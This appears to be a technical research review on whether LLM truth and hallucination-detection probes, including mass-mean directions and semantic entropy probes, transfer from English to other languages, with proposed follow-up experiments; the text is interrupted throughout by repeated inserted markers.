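All three probes have an AUROC of 1 in English. In the target language, the linear probe's AUROC is still 1, the two-unit network's is 0.5 because it gives every answer the same score, and the three-unit network's is 0. The two networks differ only where x is above 3, and no English answers fall in that region, so English labels can't be used to choose between them.

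Datta and colleagues' network has more than enough parameters to behave this way. Its first layer has about a million weights when the input is the 4,096-dimensional states of Llama 3.1 8B, and the team trained it on roughly 2,000 English answers per factual task. Kyriakou and colleagues trained only about 4,100 parameters on roughly 3,700 answers.

None of the four studies in the first table compares a linear probe with a network on the same transferred hidden states, so the effect of probe type also has to be inferred. Alansari and colleagues' network transferred between English and Arabic with almost no loss for Phi-4-mini, but their rescaling had already removed any common shift in the features.

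Datta and colleagues could test this explanation with the activations they already have by shifting the Urdu states so that their average matches the English one, then running the English-trained network again. A clear rise in AUROC would suggest that the hidden units were responsible, since the same correction can't change a linear probe's AUROC. If AUROC stayed near 0.5, a common shift could not be the main problem.

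### What the choice of metric can explain

A shift common to all examples moves a linear probe's scores across the cut-off without reordering them, so it lowers the probe's accuracy but not its AUROC. This explains much of the poor transfer that Xiao and colleagues found in early layers. It can't explain why Kyriakou and colleagues disagree with Datta and colleagues, because both teams report AUROC. Datta and colleagues report drops relative to English, but that can't explain the disagreement either, because the transfer gaps above compare both teams' probes with probes trained on the test language.

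The best token can also depend on the metric. French-trained probes on Qwen3 were better at ranking at the last answer token than at the last query token (AUROC 0.73 versus 0.67), but worse calibrated (ECE 0.24 versus 0.17). These figures are averages over the other five languages and both question sets.

### An experiment that varies one choice at a time

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* has the closest existing design. It trains linear probes on Hindi or English and tests them on Hinglish, a mixture of the two, at each layer and token position. It also compares the linear probe with a network of 64 hidden units, but only at the best layer and only when both are trained and tested on the same language condition. Adding that network to the transfer tests would allow the two probes to be compared on transfer. However, Hinglish shares words with both Hindi and English, so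 good transfer to it would not show that probes also transfer well to Bengali or Urdu.

A decisive experiment could use Llama 3.1 8B and Datta and colleagues' factual questions, which exist in five languages. The model would answer each question once, and researchers would label each answer once, with native speakers checking a sample in every language. The researchers would save the hidden states of all 32 layers at the last query token, the first answer token and the last answer token. For about 37,000 answers, this would take roughly 29 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

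Every probe would then use the same answers and labels. The researchers would cross three choices of layer (the last, a middle one and an average of all) with the three tokens and two types of probe (linear and 256 hidden units), which gives 18 designs. For each design, they would train an English probe and an in-language probe, keeping all translations of a question on the same side of the split. The possible causes predict different patterns:

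| Main cause of poor transfer | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The last layer | The gap shrinks in the middle layer, with either type of probe |
| Hidden units under a shift | The gap is smaller for linear probes, and correcting the average state raises AUROC only for the networks |
| Names in the answer | In the middle layer, the gap is small at the last query token and grows at the answer tokens |
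| The languages or the questions | The gap stays near 0.2 in all 18 designs |

More than one cause could contribute, and the crossed design would also show how they interact. For example, using the last layer might hurt transfer only at the first answer token, where its state is closest to a name in the target language.

If the gap stayed near 0.2 throughout, the next step would be to run the same 18 designs on MKQA in the languages that Kyriakou and colleagues used, scoring dates, numbers and names separately. If the probes transferred well on the mixed set but not within each type, that would mean they had mostly learned which types of question the model often gets wrong.

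## Whether multilingual models share one truth direction

Researchers who call a model's representation of truth "universal" or "language-independent" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Truth can be read in every language | In each language, a probe trained on that language separates true statements from false ones |
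| One direction reads it in every language | A probe trained on one language separates true from false statements in the others, without new labels |
| The model uses that direction when it answers | Moving hidden states along a direction found in one language changes the model's answers in another |

Each claim can be true without the next. Ahmad and colleagues trained their Arabic probes on Arabic labels, so their results support only the first claim. Xiao and colleagues went further and found a single surface that separates true from false statements in eight languages, but they needed labels from all eight to find it. Testing the third claim requires an intervention, because a hidden state can contain information that no later layer uses.

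### Mass-mean probes and causal tests in English

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested all the steps of this argument except the change of language. They gave Llama 2 models simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", whose truth the models were very likely to know. They then computed the difference between two average hidden states:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average state for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones. The basic mass-mean probe gives a centred state x the score sigmoid(θ·x). When the test statements come from the same distribution as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark use a corrected version:

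p(x) = sigmoid(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the states vary within the true and false groups. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ tilts the probe away from directions in which states vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, finds this tilted direction when data is unlimited and both groups have the same covariance. An ordinary probe's direction can therefore differ from the direction in which hidden states shift between false and true statements.

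In the causal test, Marks and Tegmark prompted the model with two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label. They added θ to the hidden states of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured the change in the gap between the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. An effect of 0 means the gap did not change, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones, or true statements FALSE as confidently as false ones.

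| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City statements and their negations, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Both kinds of probe classified the test statements about equally well, but in the 13B model the mass-mean direction had about twice the effect. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the probe's direction.

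The last row shows that steering experiments can mislead too. That direction separates likely from unlikely text and is a poor guide to truth in general, yet steering along it still changed many of the model's verdicts. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the test statements, so pushing a state towards "likely" may have had much the same effect as pushing it towards "true". The statements were about the meanings of Spanish words but were written in English, so the experiment did not test transfer between languages.

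### Negation and the German test

Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. They approximate each hidden state as

state ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, reverses under negation.

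| Statement | Position relative to μ |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Poland (false) | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Poland (true) | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −t_G + t_P |

A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the average score of the true ones minus that of the false ones is proportional to

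(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe ranks negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, does no better than chance if they are equally long, and ranks the statements backwards if t_P is longer. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets researchers separate the two directions. In Llama 3 8B, t_G alone separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

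The team then tested German, using the translation service DeepL to translate 50 statements on each of six topics, along with their negations, for 600 in total. The first author, a native speaker, checked the translations. Classifiers trained only on English were a few percentage points less accurate in German than in English. When the team added the German statements to an analysis of how hidden states vary with truth, no third major direction appeared.

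This supports the second claim, especially since a shift between the languages would have lowered accuracy. But German is closely related to English, and many names are the same in both, as in "John Atanasoff lebte in den U.S.A." Each set also has only 50 statements, so the sampling error for a classifier that is right 90% of the time is about 4 percentage points. "Universal" in the title mainly refers to Bürger and colleagues finding the same two directions in several model families, not to a broad test of languages.

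### Differences between models, layers and instructions

Later work on English found that truth directions are less stable than this suggests. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

| Model | Successful topics out of six |
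|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that only more capable models represent truth consistently. They also checked that the direction came from the model and not from training the probes. On statements about animals, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 1.0, which fell to between 0.50 and 0.58 when the team replaced the model's weights with random ones.

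The weaker models may still have a general truth direction, even though their probes fail on negated statements. By the formula above, a probe trained on affirmative statements fails whenever t_P is longer than t_G, even if t_G exists. Bürger and colleagues found t_G in Llama 2 13B, a model for which Bao and colleagues report two failures. The general direction may be more dominant in stronger models.

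The choice of layer matters as well. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated ones, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. In the middle layers it ranked them correctly. The team also measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained:

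- At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%.
- At layer 12, each explained about a third.
- In later layers, t_G explained more than t_P.

The formula predicts this pattern, which may also explain why Bao and colleagues got mixed results for Llama 3.1 8B. They probed the base model at layer 12, close to where the two directions balance, and might have succeeded on more topics a few layers later.

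The same thing could happen between languages. Suppose a model separates truth from sentence form at layer 12 in English but only at layer 18 in Bengali. A comparison at layer 14 would find two different truth directions, even though the languages share one in later layers. Studies that compare languages at a single layer can't rule this out.

Even within English, one direction did not work for every kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. It scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. But at layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 averaged 0.96 on simple facts about cities. Since a direction can transfer from arithmetic to geography but not from short lists to longer ones, a failure to transfer between languages could also be due more to task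 difficulty than to language.

Instructions also changed the probe directions. With "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new directions for simple facts were nearly at right angles to the original ones. These experiments used models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may be more consistent.

### Probe vectors in sixteen languages

*Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that compares probe directions across many languages. The team used Google Translate to translate 1,496 of Marks and Tegmark's city statements into 15 other languages and trained a separate probe for each language and layer. The next table shows the accuracy of these probes on the language they were trained on. Li and colleagues count English, German, French, Chinese, Spanish, Russian and Indonesian as high-resource, and the other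 nine languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Burmese, as low-resource.

| Model | English | Other high-resource languages (average) | Low-resource languages (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

The Qwen results do not necessarily contradict the first claim, that truth can be read in every language. Of the 27 low-resource scores for Qwen, 21 are below 0.5, and some are too far below it to be due to chance. With about 300 test statements, random guessing has a sampling error of about 0.03, and the score for Burmese in Qwen 0.5B is 0.33.

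Without a signal, scores would be near 0.5, so something else must be pushing these scores lower. One possible cause is the random split of statements into training and test sets. If the data contain one true and one false statement about the same city, the split will often separate them. A probe that memorises the city's label in training would then give the test statement the same label, which is always wrong. Keeping both statements about a city on the same side of the split would show whether this happened. Translation errors, especially in city names, could also have lowered the scores.

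Gemma 7B did much better, reaching at least 0.70 in eight of the nine low-resource languages but only 0.54 in Oriya. The contrast between the two 7B models suggests that the results depend heavily on the model as well as the language. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

Li and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. German and French had similarities with English above 0.6 in most layers of Qwen 1.8B, while similarities involving low-resource languages usually stayed below 0.3. These probes were trained to distinguish positive from negative hotel reviews, not true from false statements, but the researchers report the same general pattern for the city statements. They did not test any probe on a language other than the one it was trained on, so the study provides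 no direct evidence of transfer.

### Why a low cosine does not prove that the signals differ

If a probe barely works, most of its weight vector is noise, and noise in one language will not line up with noise in another. The low cosines for Tamil and Oriya in the Qwen models may show only that the probes were poor. Li and colleagues also trained on about 1,200 city statements, fewer than the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state of Qwen 7B, so many different directions can fit the training data. Even two good English probes, trained on different halves of the data, could have a cosine well below 1. Without knowing that cosine, we can't tell how much of the gap between English and Hindi is due to language.

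A cosine of 0.3 probably reflects some overlap between the directions. Two random directions in the 2,048 dimensions of Qwen 1.8B typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, though this baseline can be higher for real hidden states because they vary much more in some directions than others.

A more basic problem is that hidden states can contain the same information more than once. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1) in both English and Hindi. One probe uses only the first coordinate and another uses only the second. The cosine between their directions is 0, but each probe works perfectly in both languages.

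Differences in noise can also turn two probes apart when truth has exactly the same effect in both languages. Let Δ be the difference between the average true and false states in the target language, and Σ the covariance within each group. If both groups are normally distributed, a probe with direction v has

AUROC = Φ(v·Δ / √(2vᵀΣv))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Now let Δ be (2, 2) in both languages. In English, the first number varies with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of 3. In Hindi it is the other way round. Logistic regression relies on the less noisy number, so with enough data its direction is (9, 1) in English and (1, 9) in Hindi. The mass-mean direction ignores the noise and is the same in both.

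| Type of probe | Cosine between languages | In-language AUROC | Transferred AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Mass-mean | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Only the noise differs between English and Hindi, but this makes truth appear to have nearly separate directions in the two languages when measured with logistic regression probes. The mass-mean probe is less accurate but transfers better here. This advantage is not general, since Kyriakou and colleagues' linear probe usually outperformed their mass-mean probe on models' own answers.

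Poulis and colleagues found that probes transferred partly despite low cosines between their weight vectors. Their probes for simple facts with and without the instruction were nearly at right angles. Yet for single statements about cities, probes trained without the instruction did much worse on states produced with it, but only at certain layers. Testing a probe on another language is therefore a better measure of a shared direction than comparing weight vectors. Cosines are easier to interpret when they compare mass-mean vectors, because these don't change with the noise.

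### Grammaticality probes as a comparison

Grammaticality might also have a direction shared across languages. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) fitted mass-mean probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences, then tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a probe as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points.

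English probes succeeded only slightly less often than same-language probes in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, but far less often in Qwen3 4B and OLMo 7B. Since the probes and sentences were the same, the models must differ in how much of this direction their languages share. Li and Kim point out that the Llama models were explicitly trained on multilingual text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 is also multilingual.

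Grammaticality is in one respect a harder test of cross-lingual transfer than truth. A truth probe could benefit when the same fact appears in both languages. Whether a Hebrew sentence is grammatical depends on the rules of Hebrew, so a probe trained on English that classifies it correctly must detect something more abstract than the sentence's content.

All these probes read the final hidden layer, so their success in Llama 3.1 8B is further evidence that using the last layer does not by itself prevent transfer. However, successful probes fitted and tested on the same non-English language averaged only about 61% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, so a direction can be shared between languages and still be too weak for a practical detector.

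### English-centred or neutral middle layers

Research on the middle layers suggests how a shared direction could arise. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024) gave Llama 2 models prompts in other languages and used the output matrix to turn hidden states from earlier layers into words. The middle layers often favoured the English word for the right answer, and later layers switched to the word in the target language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) found a similar pattern for words that carry much of a sentence's meaning. It also found that steering vectors computed from English text worked better than those computed from text in the output language.

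Dumas and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, argue that models represent concepts in a more language-neutral space. They averaged a concept's hidden states over several languages and inserted the average into a model that was translating the concept. The translations improved, which would be surprising if the model depended on an English representation. This view may be closer to the English-centered one than it seems, since a language-neutral representation could lie nearest to the English word because most of the training text was in English.

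Both views are compatible with middle layers that encode which language a text is in. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German. The probes' accuracy, averaged over layers and languages, was about 96% for Llama 3.1 8B and 95% for Qwen2.5-7B. A shared space must therefore encode both the meaning and the language of a text.

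*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) showed that models also use information about language. Srivastav found the direction that best separated Chinese from English in Qwen 3.5 2B and added a multiple of it to the hidden states at layer 18. The model's replies to English prompts were then 99% Chinese characters, compared with 3% after a random change of the same size. When Srivastav removed the language component at the last layer, the share of Chinese characters in replies to Chinese prompts fell from 89% to 18%, and the model mostly switched to English.

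Removing the component from early or middle layers had no such effect. The experiment therefore shows that English is the default output language, but leaves open whether the model works out its answer in English.

For truth probes, the two views differ mainly in whether they predict that English will be the best source language. Kyriakou and colleagues compared English with French and found no sign that it is.

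### Steering truth across languages

The most direct test of the third claim would be to add a truth direction found in English to the hidden states of false Hindi statements and check whether the model then labels them as true. In the closest experiments, Ahmad and colleagues' RoSh moved whole states to where the English ones lie rather than along a truth direction, and Schut and colleagues steered across languages without using truth directions.

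*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) describes attempts to reduce factual disagreements between languages by changing how a 12-billion-parameter model responds to English prompts. One method, contrastive activation addition, adds the difference between two average hidden states, much like a mass-mean vector. It could change answers on a benchmark, but the effect did not reliably extend beyond it. Adding suitable context to the prompt worked well, which suggests that the model already had much of the information it needed. Because the goal was agreement between languages, the results don't show whether they share a truth direction.

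The missing test would require few changes to Marks and Tegmark's method. Researchers could compare the English truth direction's effect on Hindi statements with the effects of three other directions: a Hindi truth direction, a random direction of the same length, and a direction that separates likely from unlikely Hindi text. The third claim would gain support if the English direction had nearly as much effect as the Hindi truth direction and clearly more than the other two. Repeating the test with different answer words would show whether the direction changes the model's verdict or only makes the word TRUE more likely.

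### From given statements to a model's own mistakes

Even if such a test found one direction that separated true from false statements in every language, a detector trained on English mistakes could still fail in Hindi, because detecting mistakes is a different problem from classifying statements.

Marks and Tegmark limit their claim to factual statements and exclude whether a model answers questions correctly. They also chose facts that the models had very likely learned. A hallucination detector is needed when the model has not learned the answer or has learned a wrong one. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama model answers in Hindi that Albemarle is the capital of Irion County, its hidden states may fall on the true side of the truth direction. The English probe would then label the wrong answer as true, even though it transferred to Hindi as intended.

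Bürger and colleagues tested their English-trained classifier on a model's own words, and it correctly identified 94% of clear lies and truthful replies. But in those tests the prompt supplied the facts. In one, an estate agent knows a house has termites and tells the buyer there are none. A probe can detect a lie as long as the model represents the truth somewhere in its hidden states, but when the model makes an honest mistake, the correct answer may not be there.

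A truth direction might still help detect uncertainty if statements the model knows nothing about fall between the true and false groups, since a score near the middle would then suggest that the model doesn't know. But for this to work in Hindi, unknown statements would have to fall in the same place as in English, and testing on well-known facts can't show whether they do. A truth direction is even less useful for predicting correctness at the end of the question, because there is no answer yet to classify as true or false.

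Some of the signal carries over from statements to answers in English. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and report that the probes generalised to answers Llama 3.1 8B generated to trivia questions. Poulis and colleagues describe the transfer to question answering as weaker than the transfer to logical variations of the statements.

English-trained classifiers lost only a few points of accuracy on given statements in German, but Datta and colleagues' English-trained detectors transferred badly to models' own German answers. The studies also used different probe designs, so we can't attribute the gap to the task alone. Still, English and German can evidently look closely aligned in one experiment and poorly aligned in another.

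## Probes trained on semantic entropy compared with probes trained on correctness

Datta and colleagues trained their detectors on correctness labels, but detectors could also be trained on semantic entropy. Kossen and colleagues found that, in English, semantic entropy probes generalized better to unfamiliar questions than correctness probes did. If they also generalize better to unfamiliar languages, training on semantic entropy might improve transfer without any target-language data.

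### Ten answers in three groups

To estimate semantic entropy, researchers sample several answers to one question and group those that mean the same thing. With N answers, of which n_k fall into group k, the estimate is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k = n_k / N

Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times. Six answers are versions of "Canberra", three are versions of "Sydney" and one is "Melbourne". With natural logarithms,

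H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give log 10, or 2.30. (The formula printed in *Semantic Entropy Probes* divides n_k by the number of groups instead of the number of answers. This must be a slip, because the "probabilities" in this example would then be 2, 1 and 0.33.)

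Kossen and colleagues grouped two answers together if each entailed the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would share a group, but "Paris" and "a city in France" would not, because the second does not entail the first. To check entailment, they used DeBERTa-Large, a small entailment model, for short answers and GPT-3.5 for full sentences.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of semantic entropy. If a model gives three possible answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the rarest one will be missing from about 35% of sets of ten. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduced this noise with a Bayesian estimate that also uses the probability the model assigned to each sampled answer. Their method needed 59% as many samples to detect hallucinations equally well.

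### Training the probe

For each question, Kossen and colleagues first had the model generate an answer by choosing the most likely token at each step, and saved the hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, and computed the semantic entropy. The probe learns to predict from one saved state whether this entropy is high or low, so it needs no extra samples at test time.

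The cut between high and low comes from the data. The team chose the threshold that minimises the squared distances of the entropies from the average of their own group. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.0:

| Low group | High group | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3, 0.9, 1.6, 2.0 | 1.70 |
| 0, 0.3 | 0.9, 1.6, 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.9 | 1.6, 2.0 | 0.50 |
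| 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.50 |

The third split is best, so the Canberra question, at 0.90, would count as low. Splitting the questions in half worked almost as well in the team's tests.

The semantic entropy probes were linear and were trained on about 2,000 questions for short answers and 1,000 for long ones. At the last answer token, they predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the question set. They did only slightly worse at the last query token, before the model had generated anything. A system could therefore decline a question likely to produce inconsistent answers without answering it first.

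Some of this success probably comes from recognising the type of question. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with many yes/no questions, probes scored very highly even on the early layers of Llama-2-7B. Yes/no questions tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers. The team suspects that the probes were mostly detecting these questions.

But question type can't fully explain the probe's predictions. When the team added passages containing the answers to trivia questions, the predicted probability of high entropy fell from its usual level of about 0.9, even though the questions were the same and the probe had never seen such passages in training.

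### Familiar and unseen tasks in English

Kossen and colleagues then used both kinds of probe to predict whether answers were correct. They tested five models on BioASQ and three general question sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ Open.

Neither label was clearly better when probes were tested on the task they were trained on. With Llama-2-7B, correctness probes did better in most layers on every dataset except NQ Open. But across all the models and answer lengths, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.028 in favour of entropy probes to 0.020 in favour of correctness probes. This is a good result for the entropy probes because they were trained without reference answers.

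Entropy probes outperformed correctness probes on unseen tasks for every model. Each probe was trained on one question set and tested on the others. Each kind of probe used the combined hidden states of the five neighbouring layers that worked best on the training task.

| Model | Number of layers | Layers for entropy probe | Layers for correctness probe | Entropy probe's lead in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
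| Mistral 7B | 32 | 28–32 | 12–16 | 0.105 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 32 | 21–25 | 25–29 | 0.099 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 28–32 | 18–22 | 0.077 |
| Llama-2-70B (two answer lengths) | 80 | 74–80 | 75–80 | 0.079 and 0.022 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 76–80 | 31–35 | 0.062 |

The choice of layers doesn't seem to explain the entropy probes' lead. The lead was nearly as large for Phi-3 Mini, where both probes used similar layers, as for Mistral 7B, where they used layers that were far apart. With Llama-2-7B, entropy probes also did better on unseen tasks when the team compared the probes layer by layer.

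Kossen and colleagues suggest two explanations. Hidden states may represent uncertainty more directly than correctness, because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the facts and on an answer key that may contain errors. In support, they found that entropy was easier to predict from hidden states than correctness was. Alternatively, correctness probes may learn shortcuts that work only on the training task, such as recognising a subject on which the model usually answers correctly.

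The lead was especially large on BioASQ, so that set's yes/no questions may explain part of the average lead. Entropy probes were still less accurate than computing semantic entropy from ten extra answers, but they need less computation.

Searches of the preprint literature found neither a clear replication of this comparison nor a clear failure to replicate it. *SEReDeEP* (2025) builds semantic entropy probes into a detector for models that answer from retrieved documents. It cites a loss of only about 10% in precision compared with sampling as a reason to use the probes, but does not test them again. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) uses thresholded semantic entropy to test whether the hidden states of a web-search agent contain information about its uncertainty. This extends the method to a new setting, but does not test whether entropy labels make better hallucination detectors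 than correctness labels.

### Sampled semantic entropy in five languages

Datta and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy, computed from sampled answers, predicts wrong answers in each language, but they did not train a probe on it. They grouped the 20 sampled answers to each question using LaBSE, a multilingual model that turns a text into a vector. Answers went into the same group if the cosine similarity of their vectors was above 0.75, a threshold the team set after native speakers inspected the results. The team then added up the probabilities of the answers in each group rather than counting the answers.

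The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four models.

| Task | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Country | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Official language | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| STEM | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.56 | – |
| Humanities | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 | – |

Across the three factual tasks, the average is 0.72 in English and about 0.66 in each of the other languages. It is no higher in German than in Urdu, although the models answer far more questions correctly in German. Semantic entropy can evidently remain informative even in a language where a model often makes mistakes.

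These averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | English, factual tasks | Urdu, factual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy predicted the largest model's mistakes better in Urdu than in English, but for the smallest model it was not much better than chance in Urdu. These scores are a rough guide to how well an entropy probe could detect wrong answers in Urdu. A probe could exceed them, because training on many noisy labels can average out some of the noise.

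Errors in the correctness labels also affect the scores. For Llama 70B on capitals in Urdu, the automatic check marked 31% of answers as correct and disagreed with a human on 20% of a sample of 50. Outside English, most such disagreements were right answers in an unexpected spelling. If all the Urdu ones were, about 29% of the answers marked wrong were right. If those answers also had the same spread of entropies as other right answers, the measured AUROC of 0.69 would correspond to about 0.77 with accurate labels.

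Spelling could also push the score the other way. If a model alternates between two spellings of the right town, its answers may be split into two groups, which raises the entropy, while the check marks the less common spelling as wrong. Semantic entropy would then appear to detect a mistake the model didn't make.

The low scores on exam questions may have a simpler cause in how the answers were grouped. The prompt asked for a letter followed by an explanation of 20 words. If LaBSE encoded the whole response, the explanations could have caused answers with different letters to be grouped together or answers with the same letter to be separated.

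*keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) provides some evidence from more languages. It describes a competition entry that used entropy over sampled answers, with no further training, to mark the hallucinated parts of an answer. The entry ranked highly in Basque, Italian and Hindi, although noise in the samples also made it mark text that was not hallucinated. Its rank does not show that it was accurate enough to rely on, because rank only compares it with other entries.

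### Would the advantage extend to a new language?

Kossen and colleagues tested probes on a move from trivia to biomedicine, but the text was still in English. Moving a probe from English to Urdu may change where the hidden states lie, even if the questions stay the same. If the Urdu states are a rotated copy of the English ones, the directions for uncertainty and correctness are both rotated. An English probe would then be unreliable on Urdu whether it was trained on semantic entropy or on correctness.

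The English results therefore carry over only if correctness probes fail in other languages for the same reason that they fail on other tasks. They may, since an English correctness probe could learn that a model usually answers questions about the capitals of American counties correctly, which is much less true in Urdu. A probe that responds to the model's uncertainty on each question would not depend on that shortcut. But an entropy probe could instead learn that questions about American counties get consistent answers, which may also hold in English but not in Urdu.

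Entropy labels need no reference answers, which is useful for training a probe directly in the target language but not for zero-shot transfer, where the labels come from English and answer keys are plentiful. For example, with 2,000 Bengali questions, a developer could generate one main answer and ten samples for each, 22,000 short answers in all, and train a Bengali entropy probe without anyone checking an answer. If such probes roughly matched correctness probes in Bengali, as they did on familiar English tasks, developers would need Bengali questions but not labelled Bengali answers.

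An entropy probe tuned on English alone might use a layer that transfers poorly to other languages. In four of the five models, the entropy probes that did best on English used layers at or near the end of the model, and the results of Kyriakou and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues suggest that using such layers can hurt transfer.

Consistent mistakes are a more basic limitation. *HACK* (2025) found hallucinations that look certain by semantic entropy, and with Mistral models there were even more of them when the sampling temperature was 0.5 instead of 1. Suppose an entropy probe transfers perfectly and always knows whether entropy is high or low. If a is the share of right answers with low entropy and b the share of wrong answers with low entropy, its AUROC for correctness is

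AUROC = (1 + a − b) / 2

Consider a probe that perfectly predicts which answers have low semantic entropy. If 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong answers have low entropy, the probe predicts correctness with a balanced accuracy of 0.80. If those shares are 70% and 50% in another language, balanced accuracy drops to 0.60, although the probe still predicts entropy perfectly. Every mistake that a model repeats consistently increases the share of wrong answers with low entropy.

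Finally, the labels depend on grouping answers correctly. In the example with groups of 6, 3 and 1, splitting the six Canberra answers into groups of 4 and 2 because of a spelling difference raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.28. Wrongly merging Canberra with Sydney lowers it to 0.33. Many grouping tools were built for English. For example, *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, uses an entailment model trained on English sentence pairs. LaBSE covers many languages, but it measures similarity rather than identical meaning, so the names of two different towns can have similar vectors.

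In zero-shot transfer, errors in grouping target-language answers by meaning don't affect the English training labels. They distort the test only if researchers score the probe on target-language entropy. But as with faulty correctness labels, a probe trained on Urdu entropy could learn the errors, which would make the transfer gap look larger than it is.

### The missing transfer experiment

Searches of the preprint literature also found no test of a semantic entropy probe trained on English and applied to other languages. The experiment should take little work. Datta and colleagues have already sampled 20 answers to each question in five languages and labelled the main answers for correctness. If they kept these data, they would only need to rerun the models on the main answers to collect hidden states from more layers. Repeating the test on MKQA in the six languages Kyriakou and colleagues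 used would take about 314,000 short samples per model, at ten per question.

Both kinds of linear probe should use the same hidden states, taken from the last query token and the last answer token at a middle layer and a late layer. For each target language, researchers would train four probes: English correctness, English entropy, target-language correctness and target-language entropy. They would test how well each probe predicts whether the target-language answer is correct and whether its entropy is high. The split would again keep all translations of a question together.

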